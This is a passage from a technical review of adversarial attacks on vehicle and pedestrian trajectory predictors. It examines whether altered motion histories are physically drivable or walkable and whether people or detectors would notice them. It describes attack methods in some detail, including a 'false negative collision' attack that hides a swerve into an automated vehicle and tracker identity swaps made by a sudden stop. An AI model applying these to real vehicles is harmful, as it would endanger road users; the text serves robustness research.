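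Their dataset contains positions but no speeds or headings, so they assume that both stay constant over the first two steps. If the direction of travel changes by more than 90 degrees between steps, they treat the car as having switched between forward and reverse, because turning round in a tenth of a second would need an impossible curvature.

The limits on the controls are

$$|\delta_a|\le 2\ \text{m/s}^2,\qquad |\delta_\kappa|\le 0.05\ \text{m}^{-1},\qquad |\kappa+\delta_\kappa|\le 0.2\ \text{m}^{-1},$$

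and the altered acceleration must also lie between the lowest and highest values in the dataset. The limits on δ are relative: they restrict how far the altered driving may depart from what the driver actually did. If the driver braked at 3 m/s², the attack can choose any braking between 1 and 5 m/s². A fixed cap of 2 m/s² would have excluded the original recording.

As in AdvDO, the curvature limits are too loose for fast cars. At 15 m/s, a curvature change of 0.05 per metre adds 11 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The loose limits hardly matter in the experiment, because the altered histories have a mean curvature of 0.005 to 0.007 per metre, almost the same as in the recordings. The attacks seem to have worked mainly by changing the car's speed.

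A limit on controls does not keep the car near its original path, since small changes of speed and direction add up. Schumann and colleagues therefore add a barrier penalty to the loss. For a point at distance d from where it should be, the penalty is

$$-\ln(d_{\max}-d),\qquad d_{\max}=0.9\ \text{m}.$$

The barrier term is 0.1 at zero distance, 0.8 at 45 cm and 2.3 at 80 cm, and it grows without limit as d approaches 90 cm. If a gradient step would carry any point past 90 cm, the search halves the step until every point stays within that distance. The barrier is therefore a hard bound, but it also penalises much smaller shifts. Moving every point of the history by 45 cm cancels the gain from 0.7 m of forecast error.

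There are two ways to measure d. The *time-specific* distance compares each altered point with the recorded point at the same moment. The *trajectory-specific* distance compares it with the nearest part of the recorded path, so the car can be early or late without a penalty unless it overshoots the end of the path. Schumann and colleagues use the trajectory-specific distance for the future trajectory, where they want to preserve the turn but not its exact timing.

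### Results on 1,024 left turns

The recordings come from L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which sixteen people turned left in front of or behind an oncoming automated vehicle that always drove straight at constant speed. Schumann and colleagues applied their attacks to 1,024 of these turns. Their predictor, Trajectron++, received 12 positions at 10 Hz and forecast the next 12, a horizon of 1.2 seconds. They trained it on nuScenes as well as L-GAP, because a model that had seen only left turns might fail on any other manoeuvre an attack produced.

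They made each forecast when the oncoming vehicle could only just stop before the junction. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 0.9 seconds at constant speed. A wrong forecast at that moment could make a collision unavoidable.

The table shows the results with time-specific limits on the history. The accelerations and shifts belong to the attacks that maximised ADE.

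| Attack | ADE, attack aimed at ADE | ADE, attack aimed at FDE | Mean acceleration | Largest shift of a history point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | – |
| Positions, no dynamic limits | 4.045 m | 3.983 m | 53 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Positions, dataset limits | 3.073 m | 2.283 m | 49 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Controls | 1.030 m | 1.059 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Controls, future also limited | 0.250 m | 0.581 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

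For the attack aimed at ADE, moving from positions to controls removed 77% of the increase in error, and limiting the future as well brought the reduction to 97%. Schumann and colleagues conclude that the large errors in earlier work were probably due more to physically impossible inputs than to a failure of the predictor.

A false speed reading is enough to explain an error of 4 m within 1.2 seconds. If a forecaster extends the last measured velocity, its average displacement error (ADE) over the 12 steps is the error in that velocity times 0.65 seconds. An ADE of 4 m therefore corresponds to a velocity error of 6.2 m/s. At 10 Hz, an attacker can produce that by moving the last two points 62 cm relative to each other.

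The final errors fit this explanation. A wrong constant velocity makes the FDE 1.85 times the ADE, and the ratio is about 1.8 in all but one row of the published position-attack results. The exception is the attack aimed at ADE with time-specific limits, where the listed FDE of 3.447 m is smaller than the ADE. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the same number appears as the ADE in the next row. At the usual ratio, the FDE would be about 7.3 m.

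The dataset limits of Zhang and colleagues barely restrained the attack here, because L-GAP contains several collisions whose extreme accelerations and curvatures loosened every limit that depends on the spread of the data. The limits accept a mean acceleration of 49 m/s², about five times what good tyres can deliver, so the 3.073 m result is weak evidence of how they would work on ordinary traffic. Schumann and colleagues took their own absolute acceleration limits from the same data, so their relative limit of 2 m/s² provides nearly all the constraint. They suggest replacing the dataset's extremes with a quantile and relaxing it only for recordings that already exceed it.

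### Why 0.250 m is not the worst case

The attack aimed at FDE raised the ADE to 0.581 m, an increase more than twice that caused by the attack designed to maximise ADE. Both attacks obeyed the same limits, so the search aimed at ADE clearly stopped well short of the largest error those limits allow. Limiting the future halves the increase in error from drivable attacks when measured with the attack aimed at FDE, but removes 85% of it when measured with the attack aimed at ADE.

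The attack aimed at FDE moved points by up to 46 cm, compared with 15 cm for the attack aimed at ADE, although both could have moved them up to 90 cm. The barrier penalty is a likely cause. The search balances forecast error against this penalty for moving away from the recording. Final errors are larger than average errors, so they offset more of the same penalty.

A second comparison suggests that the search was weak. Schumann and colleagues tried a looser rule for the history, which limits the distance to the recorded path and fixes the timing of only the last point. Every history that satisfies the time-specific limits also satisfies this rule, so a perfect search would find at least as much error under the looser rule. The actual search found less, with 0.738 m instead of 1.030 m without limits on the future, and 0.222 m instead of 0.250 m with them. Schumann and colleagues explain that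 the looser rule penalises the last point twice, and that the vehicle model carries this restriction back to the earlier points.

### How much of the remaining error is a mistake?

Limiting the future keeps the left turn possible but does not make the recorded future the most likely one. In the example of the car that veers off by 0.1 radian, the car could easily return to its recorded path within three seconds with a steady sideways acceleration of 0.7 m/s². It is still sensible to forecast that the car will continue in its new direction.

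Changes of speed cause the same difficulty as they did in AdvDO, because Schumann and colleagues let the altered future run early or late but still compare the forecast with the recorded future.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of this effect. In the control attack aimed at FDE without limits on the future, the largest shift was 0.86 m, and the mean acceleration was 1.3 m/s² higher than in the recordings. A steady extra acceleration of 1.3 m/s² along the road would produce almost exactly that shift by the end of the history and leave the car 1.4 m/s faster. If the car then held its speed, it would be 1.8 m ahead of the recorded positions on average, but the reported ADE is 1.06 m.

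With the future also limited, the largest shift was 0.46 m. If the shift built up in the same way, holding the new speed would put the car 0.96 m ahead on average, again more than the reported 0.58 m. Although these are averages over many turns and the real alterations surely varied, the predictor could have produced errors of this size just by following a car that had really changed its speed. Comparing each forecast with the altered future would have measured the predictor's mistakes better.

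One published number conflicts with this pattern, but it is probably wrong. For the control attack aimed at ADE without limits on the future, Schumann and colleagues list a mean shift of 0.525 m, which they treat as a real exception. The largest acceleration change they allow would give a mean shift of only 0.48 m, even without the 0.9 m bound, and the almost unchanged curvature allows little sideways shift. The value 0.525 also appears two rows further down as a maximum.

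### Hiding a real collision course

Earlier collision attacks are meant to cause a false alarm that makes the automated vehicle brake unnecessarily. This hardly worked on L-GAP. Drivable attacks raised the share of forecasts containing a collision from 1.5% to about 2%, and physically impossible histories raised it no further.

Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack with the opposite aim, which they call a *false negative collision* attack. The attacker's car steers into the automated vehicle while the forecast continues to look harmless. The search minimises

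$$\min_t\lVert \tilde y(t)-y_{\text{AV}}(t)\rVert+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y'(t)-\hat y(t)\rVert ,$$

where ỹ is the altered future, y_AV is the automated vehicle's path, and ŷ and ŷ′ are the mean forecasts before and after the alteration. The left-hand term brings the cars together, and the right-hand term keeps the forecast as it was. The published formula has the forecast in place of ỹ, which contradicts the explanation beside it. The 2024 master's thesis by Jeroen Hagenus, from which Schumann and colleagues developed the study, gives the version with the altered future.

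With drivable controls, 72.3% of the altered futures ended in a collision, but only 1.8% of the forecasts contained one. The forecasts stayed as close to the recorded future as without an attack, with an ADE of 0.105 to 0.123 m. Schumann and colleagues consider such a missed collision far more dangerous than a false alarm, because the automated vehicle would have at most 1.2 seconds to react.

The danger is real, but the result is weak evidence against the predictor. The attack moved the history by only 2 to 3 cm on average, and by no more than 5 to 7 cm at any point. Nearly all the change is in the future trajectory, which had no distance limit in these runs. A car that changes its acceleration by 2 m/s² can be 1.5 m ahead of its recorded position after 1.2 seconds. At 8 m/s, the permitted change in curvature can put it 2.4 m to the side. At a junction where the two cars already pass close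 to each other, shifts of this size will often be enough to cause a collision.

A driver can approach normally and then swerve. The same past fits both the safe turn and the swerve, so no predictor can tell in advance which will follow. A predictor can only give the swerve some probability, and a low one is reasonable for something so rare.

Results from the other versions of the attack support this reading. When the altered positions formed a path no car could drive, the collision rate was 71 to 74%, almost the same as with drivable paths. If the altered history had contributed much to the collisions, such different histories should have produced different rates. Schumann and colleagues do not report what happens if the history stays as recorded and only the future changes. If about 70% of those cases also ended in a collision, the rate would reflect the geometry of the junction rather than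 a weakness in Trajectron++.

The test also assumes that the automated vehicle keeps driving at its recorded speed. A real vehicle would update its forecast every tenth of a second and could start braking as soon as the swerve became visible.

### Why drivable attacks looked stronger in AdvDO

In the AdvDO experiments, the control-space attack was more effective than the position-space attack of Zhang and colleagues. On L-GAP, it produced only about a quarter of the increase that attacking positions did. These results do not necessarily contradict each other, since they compare the control-space attack with very different baselines.

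In the AdvDO comparison, the position-space attack had effective dynamic limits, and its rescaling step weakened it further. On L-GAP, one position-space attack has no such limits, and collisions in the data had loosened the other's. When Cao and colleagues attacked positions without dynamic limits in their separate defence paper, the error was also higher than AdvDO's. Both sets of results therefore fit an order in which attacks on positions without limits do the most damage, attacks on drivable controls do less, and attacks whose position changes are shrunk to fit tight limits do the least.

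A higher sampling rate widens the gap between drivable attacks and attacks that need not be drivable. Changing the distance between the last two points by 20 cm changes the apparent speed by 0.4 m/s at the 2 Hz of nuScenes and by 2 m/s at the 10 Hz of L-GAP. A drivable attack gains nothing from the higher rate, because the speed a car can pick up depends on how long it accelerates, not on the sampling rate.

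A high sampling rate may not help the predictor. In *STEP*, a benchmark for trajectory predictors, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested four models on unattacked traffic at 2, 4 and 10 Hz. The 10 Hz input generally gave the worst forecasts, which they attribute to overfitting on tiny differences. Sampling at 4 Hz instead of 10 Hz would cut the effect of a 20 cm shift on apparent speed from 2 m/s to 0.8 m/s, possibly without reducing accuracy.

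Drivable attacks also need time to take effect, and they have more of it on nuScenes. An extra acceleration of 1 m/s² over the dataset's 1.5-second history changes the car's speed by 1.5 m/s, which causes an average error of 4.9 m over the six-second forecast. On L-GAP, the same acceleration changes the speed by 1.1 m/s and causes an average error of 0.7 m. The error from a wrong guess about the driver's intentions grows even faster. A forecast that wrongly extends 1 m/s² of braking is off by 0.7 m after 1.2 seconds and by 18 m after six.

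The barrier on L-GAP is also stricter than AdvDO's mild closeness penalty. The scoring differs too, since AdvDO's main results probably average over everyone in the scene.

The drivable attacks on L-GAP have a large effect relative to the unattacked error. Without limits on the future, they multiplied the ADE by nine. With those limits, they doubled it or, when aimed at FDE, multiplied it by five. Cao and colleagues summarise their result as an increase of more than 50%. The unattacked error on L-GAP is only 11.5 cm, so a modest change in metres becomes a large percentage, but the change in metres matters more for planning.

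### The same attack on roundabouts and newer predictors

L-GAP covers one manoeuvre, and Schumann and colleagues called for tests on more varied traffic and with other history and forecast lengths. In the 2026 journal version, they used two predictors and several datasets, and again reported significant increases in error.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) gives detailed figures for attacks of this kind, which alter controls and aim to maximise ADE. It tests Trajectron++ and ADAPT, a predictor from 2023, on L-GAP and on rounD, a set of drone recordings from German roundabouts. In the rounD scenes, the attacker's car is trying to enter the roundabout in front of the automated vehicle. The ADE without any defence was:

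| Predictor and dataset | No attack | 0.25 m limit | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 m | 0.663 m | 0.844 m | 2.057 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 m | 1.867 m | 2.262 m | 2.952 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 m | 4.989 m | 5.562 m | 6.335 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 m | 0.655 m | 0.654 m | 0.747 m |

In the smoothing study, the error of Trajectron++ on L-GAP without an attack is four times what it was in the 2025 study, so the set-up must have changed. The smoothing study gives neither its sampling rate nor its forecast horizon, so the errors in metres cannot be compared between the two.

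ADAPT, the newer predictor, is not consistently safer than Trajectron++. Under the 1 m limit, its error is 44% higher on L-GAP and 88% lower on rounD, so a model's robustness on one kind of road is a poor guide to its robustness on another.

On rounD, attacks limited to 25 cm multiplied the error of Trajectron++ by 43, and quadrupling the limit added only another 27%. If the 25 cm limit covers shifts along the road as well as across it, the car's real motion can hardly have changed enough to explain a 5 m error. This result would be the best evidence in these studies that a drivable history can make a predictor fail badly.

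Rebuilding the history with a vehicle model does not seem to cause the failure on its own. The smoothing study provides a partial check. Its defence averages forecasts over several copies of the history with random noise added, and one version adds the noise to the controls and then rebuilds the positions. On unattacked rounD histories with the lowest noise level, this version raised the error of Trajectron++ to only 0.53 m, although averaging 20 forecasts may hide part of the effect of rebuilding.

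The objection is harder to dismiss for the results in *STEP*, where Schumann and colleagues used the attack with limits on the future against predictors trained on rounD. The predictors used a 4.5-second history at 4 Hz to forecast six seconds, and error was measured as the ADE of the best of six forecasts. ADAPT was fairly robust, with its error rising from 1.74 m to 2.32 m under a 1 m limit. The errors of two transformer-based predictors rose much more, from 1.36 m to 10.23 m for Wayformer and from 1.65 m to 14.49 m for AutoBot.

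AutoBot's error was between 14.47 and 14.49 m in every test, whether the limit was 25 cm or 1 m and whether the attack had targeted AutoBot, Wayformer or ADAPT. Wayformer's error varied almost as little. Schumann and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker would not need access to the victim's model, since a perturbation computed on a similar one works equally well. But an attack that exploits a model's particular weaknesses should increase the error more under a looser limit, and more for the model it targets than for others.

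A more likely cause is something common to all the altered histories. In some tests, attacks computed on other models made ADAPT slightly more accurate. Schumann and colleagues suggest this may be because the vehicle model smooths the recordings. The same smoothing could have harmed AutoBot and Wayformer if they had learned to rely on details that it removes. Passing unaltered histories through the vehicle model would show how much of the damage comes from rebuilding them, and applying random control changes of the same size would show how much any disturbance of that size would cause.

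## Pedestrian histories: weaker mechanical limits

The kinematic bicycle model rules out many altered histories because a car cannot move sideways or turn sharply. Pedestrians can step sideways, walk backwards, or stop and turn on the spot.

A limit on curvature excludes almost no pedestrian paths. Someone who walks round a circle of 0.5 m radius at 1 m/s follows a path with a curvature of 2 per metre, ten times the limit for an ordinary car, and needs only 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Someone who stops, turns and walks off in another direction leaves a path with a sharp corner, where the curvature is infinite.

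People also change speed quickly. *Stop-and-go waves induced by correlated noise in pedestrian models without inertia* (2019) argues that pedestrians have so little inertia that a first-order model, which sets their speed directly instead of computing it from acceleration, describes them more naturally. Such a model has no acceleration limit, but real walkers need some time to change speed, so limits for pedestrians have to come from measurements of speed, acceleration and gait.

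### How quickly people walk, start, stop and turn

Walking speeds on uncrowded paths average 1.34 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.26 m/s, according to *Modellierung und Simulation der Dynamik von Fussgängerströmen* (2026), a German work on simulating pedestrian flows. In the experiments reported in *How Approaching Angle, Bottleneck Width and Walking Speed Affect the Use of a Bottleneck*, people's top speeds averaged 1.5 m/s when they walked normally and 2.1 m/s when they hurried. Murtagh, Mair and colleagues (2020) caution in *Outdoor Walking Speeds of Apparently Healthy Adults* that indoor measurements are unlikely to reflect the pace people choose outdoors.

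Researchers often describe how a walker starts by assuming that the speed v approaches a desired speed v₀ over a relaxation time τ:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{v_0-v}{\tau}.$$

*Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) fitted this equation to people walking alone in a corridor and found v₀ = 1.29 m/s and τ = 0.54 s. Acceleration is highest at the start, at v₀/τ, or 2.4 m/s². *Effects of the body force on the pedestrian and the evacuation dynamics* (2020) considers a relaxation time of about 0.6 s reasonable, which would slightly lower the starting acceleration.

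Ordinary walking involves less acceleration. *Microscopic Pedestrian Flow Characteristics* (2016) gives an average of 0.68 m/s² and a maximum of 1.44 m/s² for pedestrians crossing a road. These values seem to be averages over everyone crossing at a given instant, so individuals may have accelerated harder.

Emergency reactions show how sharply pedestrians can change speed. In the laboratory tests of *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*, volunteers walking at about 1 m/s reacted to an approaching vehicle. Those who backed away slowed at 2.4 m/s² for about 0.73 s, while those who ran forward accelerated at 7.4 m/s², but only for 0.12 s. *Kinetic and Kinematic Features of Pedestrian Avoidance Behavior in Motor Vehicle Conflicts* gives a similar average of 2 m/s² for backing away, with people taking about a second to go from 1 m/s forwards to 1 m/s backwards.

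Decelerating at 2.4 m/s², someone walking at 1.3 m/s can stop in 0.54 s and 35 cm. Measurements of sideways acceleration in turns are harder to find. If people can manage the same 2.4 m/s² in any direction, a right-angle turn at constant walking speed takes about 0.8 s.

Gait adds a limit on timing, because walkers change their speed and direction mainly by where they put their feet. *Modeling Stop-and-Go Waves in Pedestrian Dynamics* (2010) uses a step length of 0.235 m plus 0.302 s times the walking speed. At 1.3 m/s, each step is therefore 63 cm long and takes 0.48 s. Common pedestrian datasets record a position every 0.4 s, which is less than the duration of a normal step. A history that reverses its acceleration at every recorded point therefore requires more frequent steps than ordinary walking, even if each acceleration is within human ability.

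### S-ATTack and its 20 cm bound

In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022) attacked six pedestrian predictors dating from 2016 to 2021. They believed theirs was the first study of how vulnerable trajectory predictors are to adversarial attacks. Their attack, S-ATTack, alters one person's history until the predictor forecasts that this person will collide with someone else. Real pedestrians rarely collide, so a predictor that has learned how people interact should seldom forecast a collision.

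The attack succeeds if, at any forecast step t, the altered person's forecast ŷ₁ comes within 20 cm of the forecast ŷⱼ for another person j:

$$\lVert\hat y_j(t)-\hat y_1(t)\rVert<0.2\ \text{m},\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_n\rVert\le 0.2\ \text{m for every history point } n.$$

The 20 cm bound on each shift δₙ is the only hard constraint. Saadatnejad and colleagues did not limit speed, acceleration or smoothness. They based the bound on the average error of systems that locate people, which they estimated at more than 20 cm per frame. Their published algorithm caps each coordinate separately, which would let a point move up to 28 cm diagonally.

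Choosing whom to collide with, and when, matters a great deal for the size of the perturbation. With d for the distance between two forecasts, S-ATTack minimises

$$\sum_{j,t} w_{j,t}\tanh(d_{j,t})+0.1\,\lVert\delta\rVert-0.5\,\lVert w\rVert ,$$

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The tanh function levels off at large distances, so people far away have little influence. The last term rewards concentrating the weight on one person and one moment, and the middle term keeps the perturbation small. The search stops as soon as it finds a forecast collision, or after 100 rounds.

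The attack made collisions appear in most scenes, using shifts well below the bound:

| Predictor | Forecasts with a collision, no attack | Under attack | Average shift per point | Acceleration if neighbouring points shift in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm | 0.8 m/s² |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm | 1.4 m/s² |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm | 0.9 m/s² |
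| Directional-Pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm | 1.1 m/s² |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm | 2.8 m/s² |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm | 1.8 m/s² |

The last column is calculated from the average shifts, assuming a step of 0.4 s. For most predictors, the accelerations are ones people reach in ordinary walking or when avoiding a car. Individual histories may involve higher accelerations, because the largest shifts exceed the average. Saadatnejad and colleagues found that S-ATTack concentrated its changes on the last few points, to which the predictors were most sensitive.

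Two forecasts that collide are implausible whatever the recorded person did next, so scoring by collisions avoids comparing the forecast with a recorded future that no longer fits the altered motion. A small shift can still change where a person seems to be going. Moving the last point 4 cm to one side and the point before it 4 cm to the other adds 0.2 m/s of sideways speed. Extending that motion at constant velocity for 12 steps, or 4.8 seconds, moves the final position by 1 m, which may be enough to put the person on course to collide with a neighbour. The predictor's mistake is that it does not forecast one of them stepping aside.

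The social-force model, an older model that explicitly avoids collisions by representing other people as repelling forces, did much better. When Saadatnejad and colleagues gave it perturbations computed on the learned predictors, it forecast collisions in at most 1.3% of cases. But it is less accurate on ordinary traffic.

### Moving one point by 20 cm

Suppose somebody walks in a straight line at 1.3 m/s, so the recorded points are 52 cm apart. An attacker moves one point in the middle of the history 20 cm forward. The distance before it grows to 72 cm and the distance after it shrinks to 32 cm, so the apparent speed goes from 1.3 to 1.8 to 0.8 m/s and back to 1.3. The acceleration computed at the shifted point changes by

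$$\frac{2\times 0.2\ \text{m}}{(0.4\ \text{s})^2}=2.5\ \text{m/s}^2 .$$

That is about as hard as the volunteers braked for an approaching vehicle, and well above the maximum of 1.44 m/s² for people crossing a road. A person could probably do it, but would have to speed up, brake hard and speed up again in little more than a second.

A sideways shift of the same size also needs 2.5 m/s². The path turns 21 degrees outward and then 42 degrees back, which gives a curvature of about 1.3 per metre. No ordinary car could follow that path, but a pedestrian could with a quick sidestep.

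S-ATTack's bound would also allow much more violent motion. If every point is shifted 20 cm, alternately forwards and backwards, the computed acceleration is 5 m/s² at each step and the apparent speed jumps between 0.3 and 2.3 m/s. This is implausible even for an emergency reaction. The fastest one reached 7.4 m/s², but it lasted only 0.12 s and added about 0.8 m/s, so positions sampled every 0.4 s would show an acceleration of no more than about 2 m/s².

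An acceleration limit of 2.4 m/s² would allow an attacker to move a single point by 19 cm, almost the whole bound. A limit of 1.44 m/s², closer to ordinary walking, would reduce this to 12 cm. Both limits allow the average shifts in the table.

As with cars, tracking noise makes such limits hard to enforce. If position errors average 20 cm and are independent from one frame to the next, the computed acceleration has a standard deviation of about 2.4 m/s² in each direction, so a person walking steadily would often appear to be making an emergency stop. The effect is smaller if the system consistently misjudges the person's distance, because an error that shifts all points equally cancels out. The 20 cm figure comes from research on locating people with cameras, so it is a poor guide to the annotation accuracy of the datasets used in the attack.

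The same noise would hinder an attacker on foot, because a 20 cm error could mask a planned shift of 4 cm. An attacker who writes false positions directly into the predictor's input avoids this problem. Random errors are much less harmful than planned perturbations. Gaussian noise that moved each point by 20 cm on average raised Directional-Pooling's collision rate from 7.3% to 17.6%, while S-ATTack's 4 cm perturbations raised it to 88%.

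### How much damage remains with smoother or smaller changes

Saadatnejad and colleagues tested whether their attack depended on jagged motion by fitting a fourth-degree polynomial to the altered history. The acceleration of such a curve can change direction at most twice along each axis, so the curve cannot zigzag from point to point. Smoothing the finished perturbation reduced the collision rate of Directional-Pooling from 88.0% to 61.6%. When the attack applied the smoothing in every round of its search, the rate was 72.0%.

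About four fifths of the increase in collisions therefore remained when the histories had to be smooth. This is much stronger evidence of a practical weakness than the unrestricted result. Smoothness still does not guarantee that a person could walk every history, since a fourth-degree polynomial shift that stays within 20 cm can require an acceleration of about 3 m/s² near the end.

In a second experiment, Saadatnejad and colleagues trained a more robust version of Directional-Pooling with a much tighter bound of 3 cm on shifts, which they apparently also used for testing. The attack still produced collisions in 37.3% of forecasts before the extra training and 14.7% after it. A 3 cm bound caps the change in computed acceleration at 0.75 m/s², or 1.1 m/s² if the bound applies to each coordinate separately. A person who moved back and forth continuously to hit every point would need about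 twice as much, which is still less than the acceleration in an emergency stop.

The remaining obstacle is precision. Shifting one point by 3 cm means walking 0.075 m/s faster for 0.4 s, and the attacker would have to time several such changes to match the moments when the victim's software records a position.

### What work since 2022 has and has not tested

Later research on pedestrian predictors has mostly continued to limit how far the input positions can shift, rather than the motion they imply. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) combines the forecasts from many noisy copies of a history, for example by taking their median, and guarantees a limit on how far the combined forecast can move when the input changes by up to a given distance. The guarantee applies equally to detector errors and deliberate attacks, so it does not need a limit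 on walking speed.

In *TrajRS* (2026), Zhang and colleagues provide a similar guarantee for the full range of forecasts a model might produce. For one pedestrian in the ETH/UCY data, they certified that a smoothed version of Trajectron++ would keep its average error below 2 m for perturbations of up to 0.73 m. This limit combines the shifts of all eight history points and corresponds to 26 cm per point if all move equally, so it covers every history within S-ATTack's 20 cm bound. However, an error below 2 m doesn't rule out a forecast collision, and Zhang and colleagues could not certify two of the other models for the same pedestrian at that threshold.

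Attacks on human motion prediction, a related task that forecasts whole-body movement from joint positions, use limits closer to gait. In *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) penalise changes to bone lengths or joint speeds. Their smallest perturbations still raised prediction errors by 22% to 295%. The penalties keep the movement similar to the original but do not check whether a person could perform it. They also require joint positions, which predictors that represent each pedestrian as a single point do not receive.

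No 2025 or 2026 attack on a pedestrian predictor appears to impose explicit limits on speed, acceleration or gait, or to test whether people can walk the altered history. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses real pedestrians, but they fool the car's cameras with patterns printed on their T-shirts and adjust their walking speed only to keep the patterns in view.

The closest case attacks the tracker, the software that links detections of the same person over time. Most trackers predict each person's next position by assuming constant velocity, then match each new detection to the person whose predicted position fits best. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who exploits this by approaching another pedestrian quickly from behind and then stopping abruptly. The tracker finds the other pedestrian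 near the position it predicted for the attacker and swaps their identities. The trajectory predictor then receives a history that combines the movements of two people.

Wang and colleagues cap the simulated attacker's speed at 3.5 m/s but set no limit on acceleration. At ten frames per second, the attacker could go from standing still to full speed in one frame, an acceleration of 35 m/s². In the main pedestrian simulations, the attacker's optimised movements succeeded in every run against SORT, the tracker Wang and colleagues designed them for. A few runs failed in another test, where the other pedestrian moved at 2.5 m/s, and a version with cars succeeded in 83% of runs.

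People cannot calculate and follow such a path as they walk, so Wang and colleagues reduced it to two simple manoeuvres, a sudden stop and a sudden start as the other person passes. Volunteers from the research team performed them in front of real cameras. The manoeuvres fooled SORT in 25% to 37.5% of attempts, compared with 6% to 16% when two people crossed paths at random. Among the six trackers in the main comparison, the highest success rate was 45%, and no attempt succeeded against StrongSORT in five of the six test conditions. A seventh tracker, DeepSORT, which matches people mainly by appearance, was fooled in 50% to 75% of attempts, although it also mixed people up in 22.5% to 40% of cases without an attack. Success rates were lower than in simulation partly because the cameras lost sight of people who walked behind one another.

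In a separate simulation with Baidu's Apollo software, the sudden stop made a pedestrian on the pavement appear to veer towards the road. Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would cross, and the car braked hard. Both people had walked in straight lines, but their combined history showed a path that neither had taken. If they were a metre apart and the tracker updated ten times a second, that history would contain a jump at 10 m/s. A simple speed limit on the predictor's input could catch the jump, unless the tracker had already smoothed it out.

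Stopping suddenly is far easier than repeatedly shifting position by a few centimetres at exact moments. No one has tested whether a person could produce S-ATTack's perturbations accurately enough to mislead a predictor.

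## Would anyone notice? Human judgement, similarity measures and detectors

Even if a car can follow an altered history, the motion may still look strange to another road user, a person reviewing recorded trajectories, or the software in the victim vehicle. Each has different information. A driver behind the attacker sees brake lights and turned wheels, but judges distances roughly and cannot know how the car would otherwise have moved. A reviewer can replay a recording and, in a study, compare it with the original. The software can check the trajectory numerically, but it has to decide within a fraction of a second and without the original.

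Most tests of stealth have used software. AdvDO seems to be the only attack on vehicle predictors whose designers also asked human reviewers, who looked at maps. No study appears to have asked drivers, in traffic or in a driving simulator, whether an attacking car looked odd.

### Five licensed drivers and fifty maps

Cao and colleagues showed five licensed drivers 50 of AdvDO's trajectories, drawn on maps with lanes, roads and crosswalks. On average, the drivers judged that 2.2 (±1.3) of the 50, or 4.4%, violated rules.

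If each of the five judges saw all 50 trajectories, they objected 11 times in total. Individual counts of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would produce exactly this mean and standard deviation. Cao and colleagues do not report whether the judges objected to the same trajectories, so with those counts, anywhere from 4 to 11 trajectories (8% to 22% of the sample) drew at least one objection.

The judges assessed whether the trajectories broke traffic rules, not whether they looked odd. A car that repeatedly speeds up and slows down within its lane may look strange without breaking any rule. Ordinary drivers also sometimes cross a solid line, and an inaccurate map can make a legal path look illegal.

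Drawings also hide most of what the attack changes. On a map that shows 50 m of road across 25 cm of screen, a 25 cm shift appears as just over a millimetre. A line on a map shows where a car went but not when, so it hides changes in speed.

Cao and colleagues also report no ratings for unaltered recordings, so some or all of the 4.4% could come from the original driving. They report none for the dataset-limit attack by Zhang and colleagues either, so their conclusion that their own trajectories are more realistic has to rest on their other measures.

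### Comparing altered motion with real motion

In *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023), 302 people made 906 choices between pairs of pedestrian trajectories, picking the one that looked "more real". The trajectories came from real pedestrians, people walking in virtual reality, and a simple synthetic model. Respondents preferred the real trajectory to the synthetic one in 89.3% of cases, and this comparison shows that they could recognise crude imitations. When the choice was between real and virtual-reality trajectories, 36.5% picked virtual reality, compared with the 50% expected if people could not tell the two apart.

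The same design would suit adversarial histories. Judges would watch animations of the recorded and altered motion and choose the more natural one. Some histories would be undrivable, to check that judges can spot an obvious fake. With 250 independent choices, as many judgements as the AdvDO study collected, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a preference of 60% to 40%. However, 50 choices from each of five people would not be fully independent.

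People's judgements would still depend on how the scene is presented. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) found that the surroundings, the design of the car and the scale of objects affected how realistic people considered simulated driving. *Trajeform* (2026) similarly warns that the results of virtual crowd studies depend heavily on the participants' experience and on details such as clothing and body animation. In *WorldLens* (2025), annotators rate the overall realism of generated driving videos, but the criteria include lighting, textures and flicker, so a high rating is weak evidence that the cars move naturally.

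The closest work on vehicle motion is *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023), which shares its first author with AdvDO. Cao and colleagues argue that fixed rules and statistical models do not capture what people perceive as realistic. They generated five versions of each of 500 nuScenes scenes and asked annotators to pick the most realistic video, or to say that none was realistic. They then trained a model on these choices and used it to help improve a traffic simulator. In the main test, the share of vehicles that collided or left the road fell from 27.1% to 5.4%.

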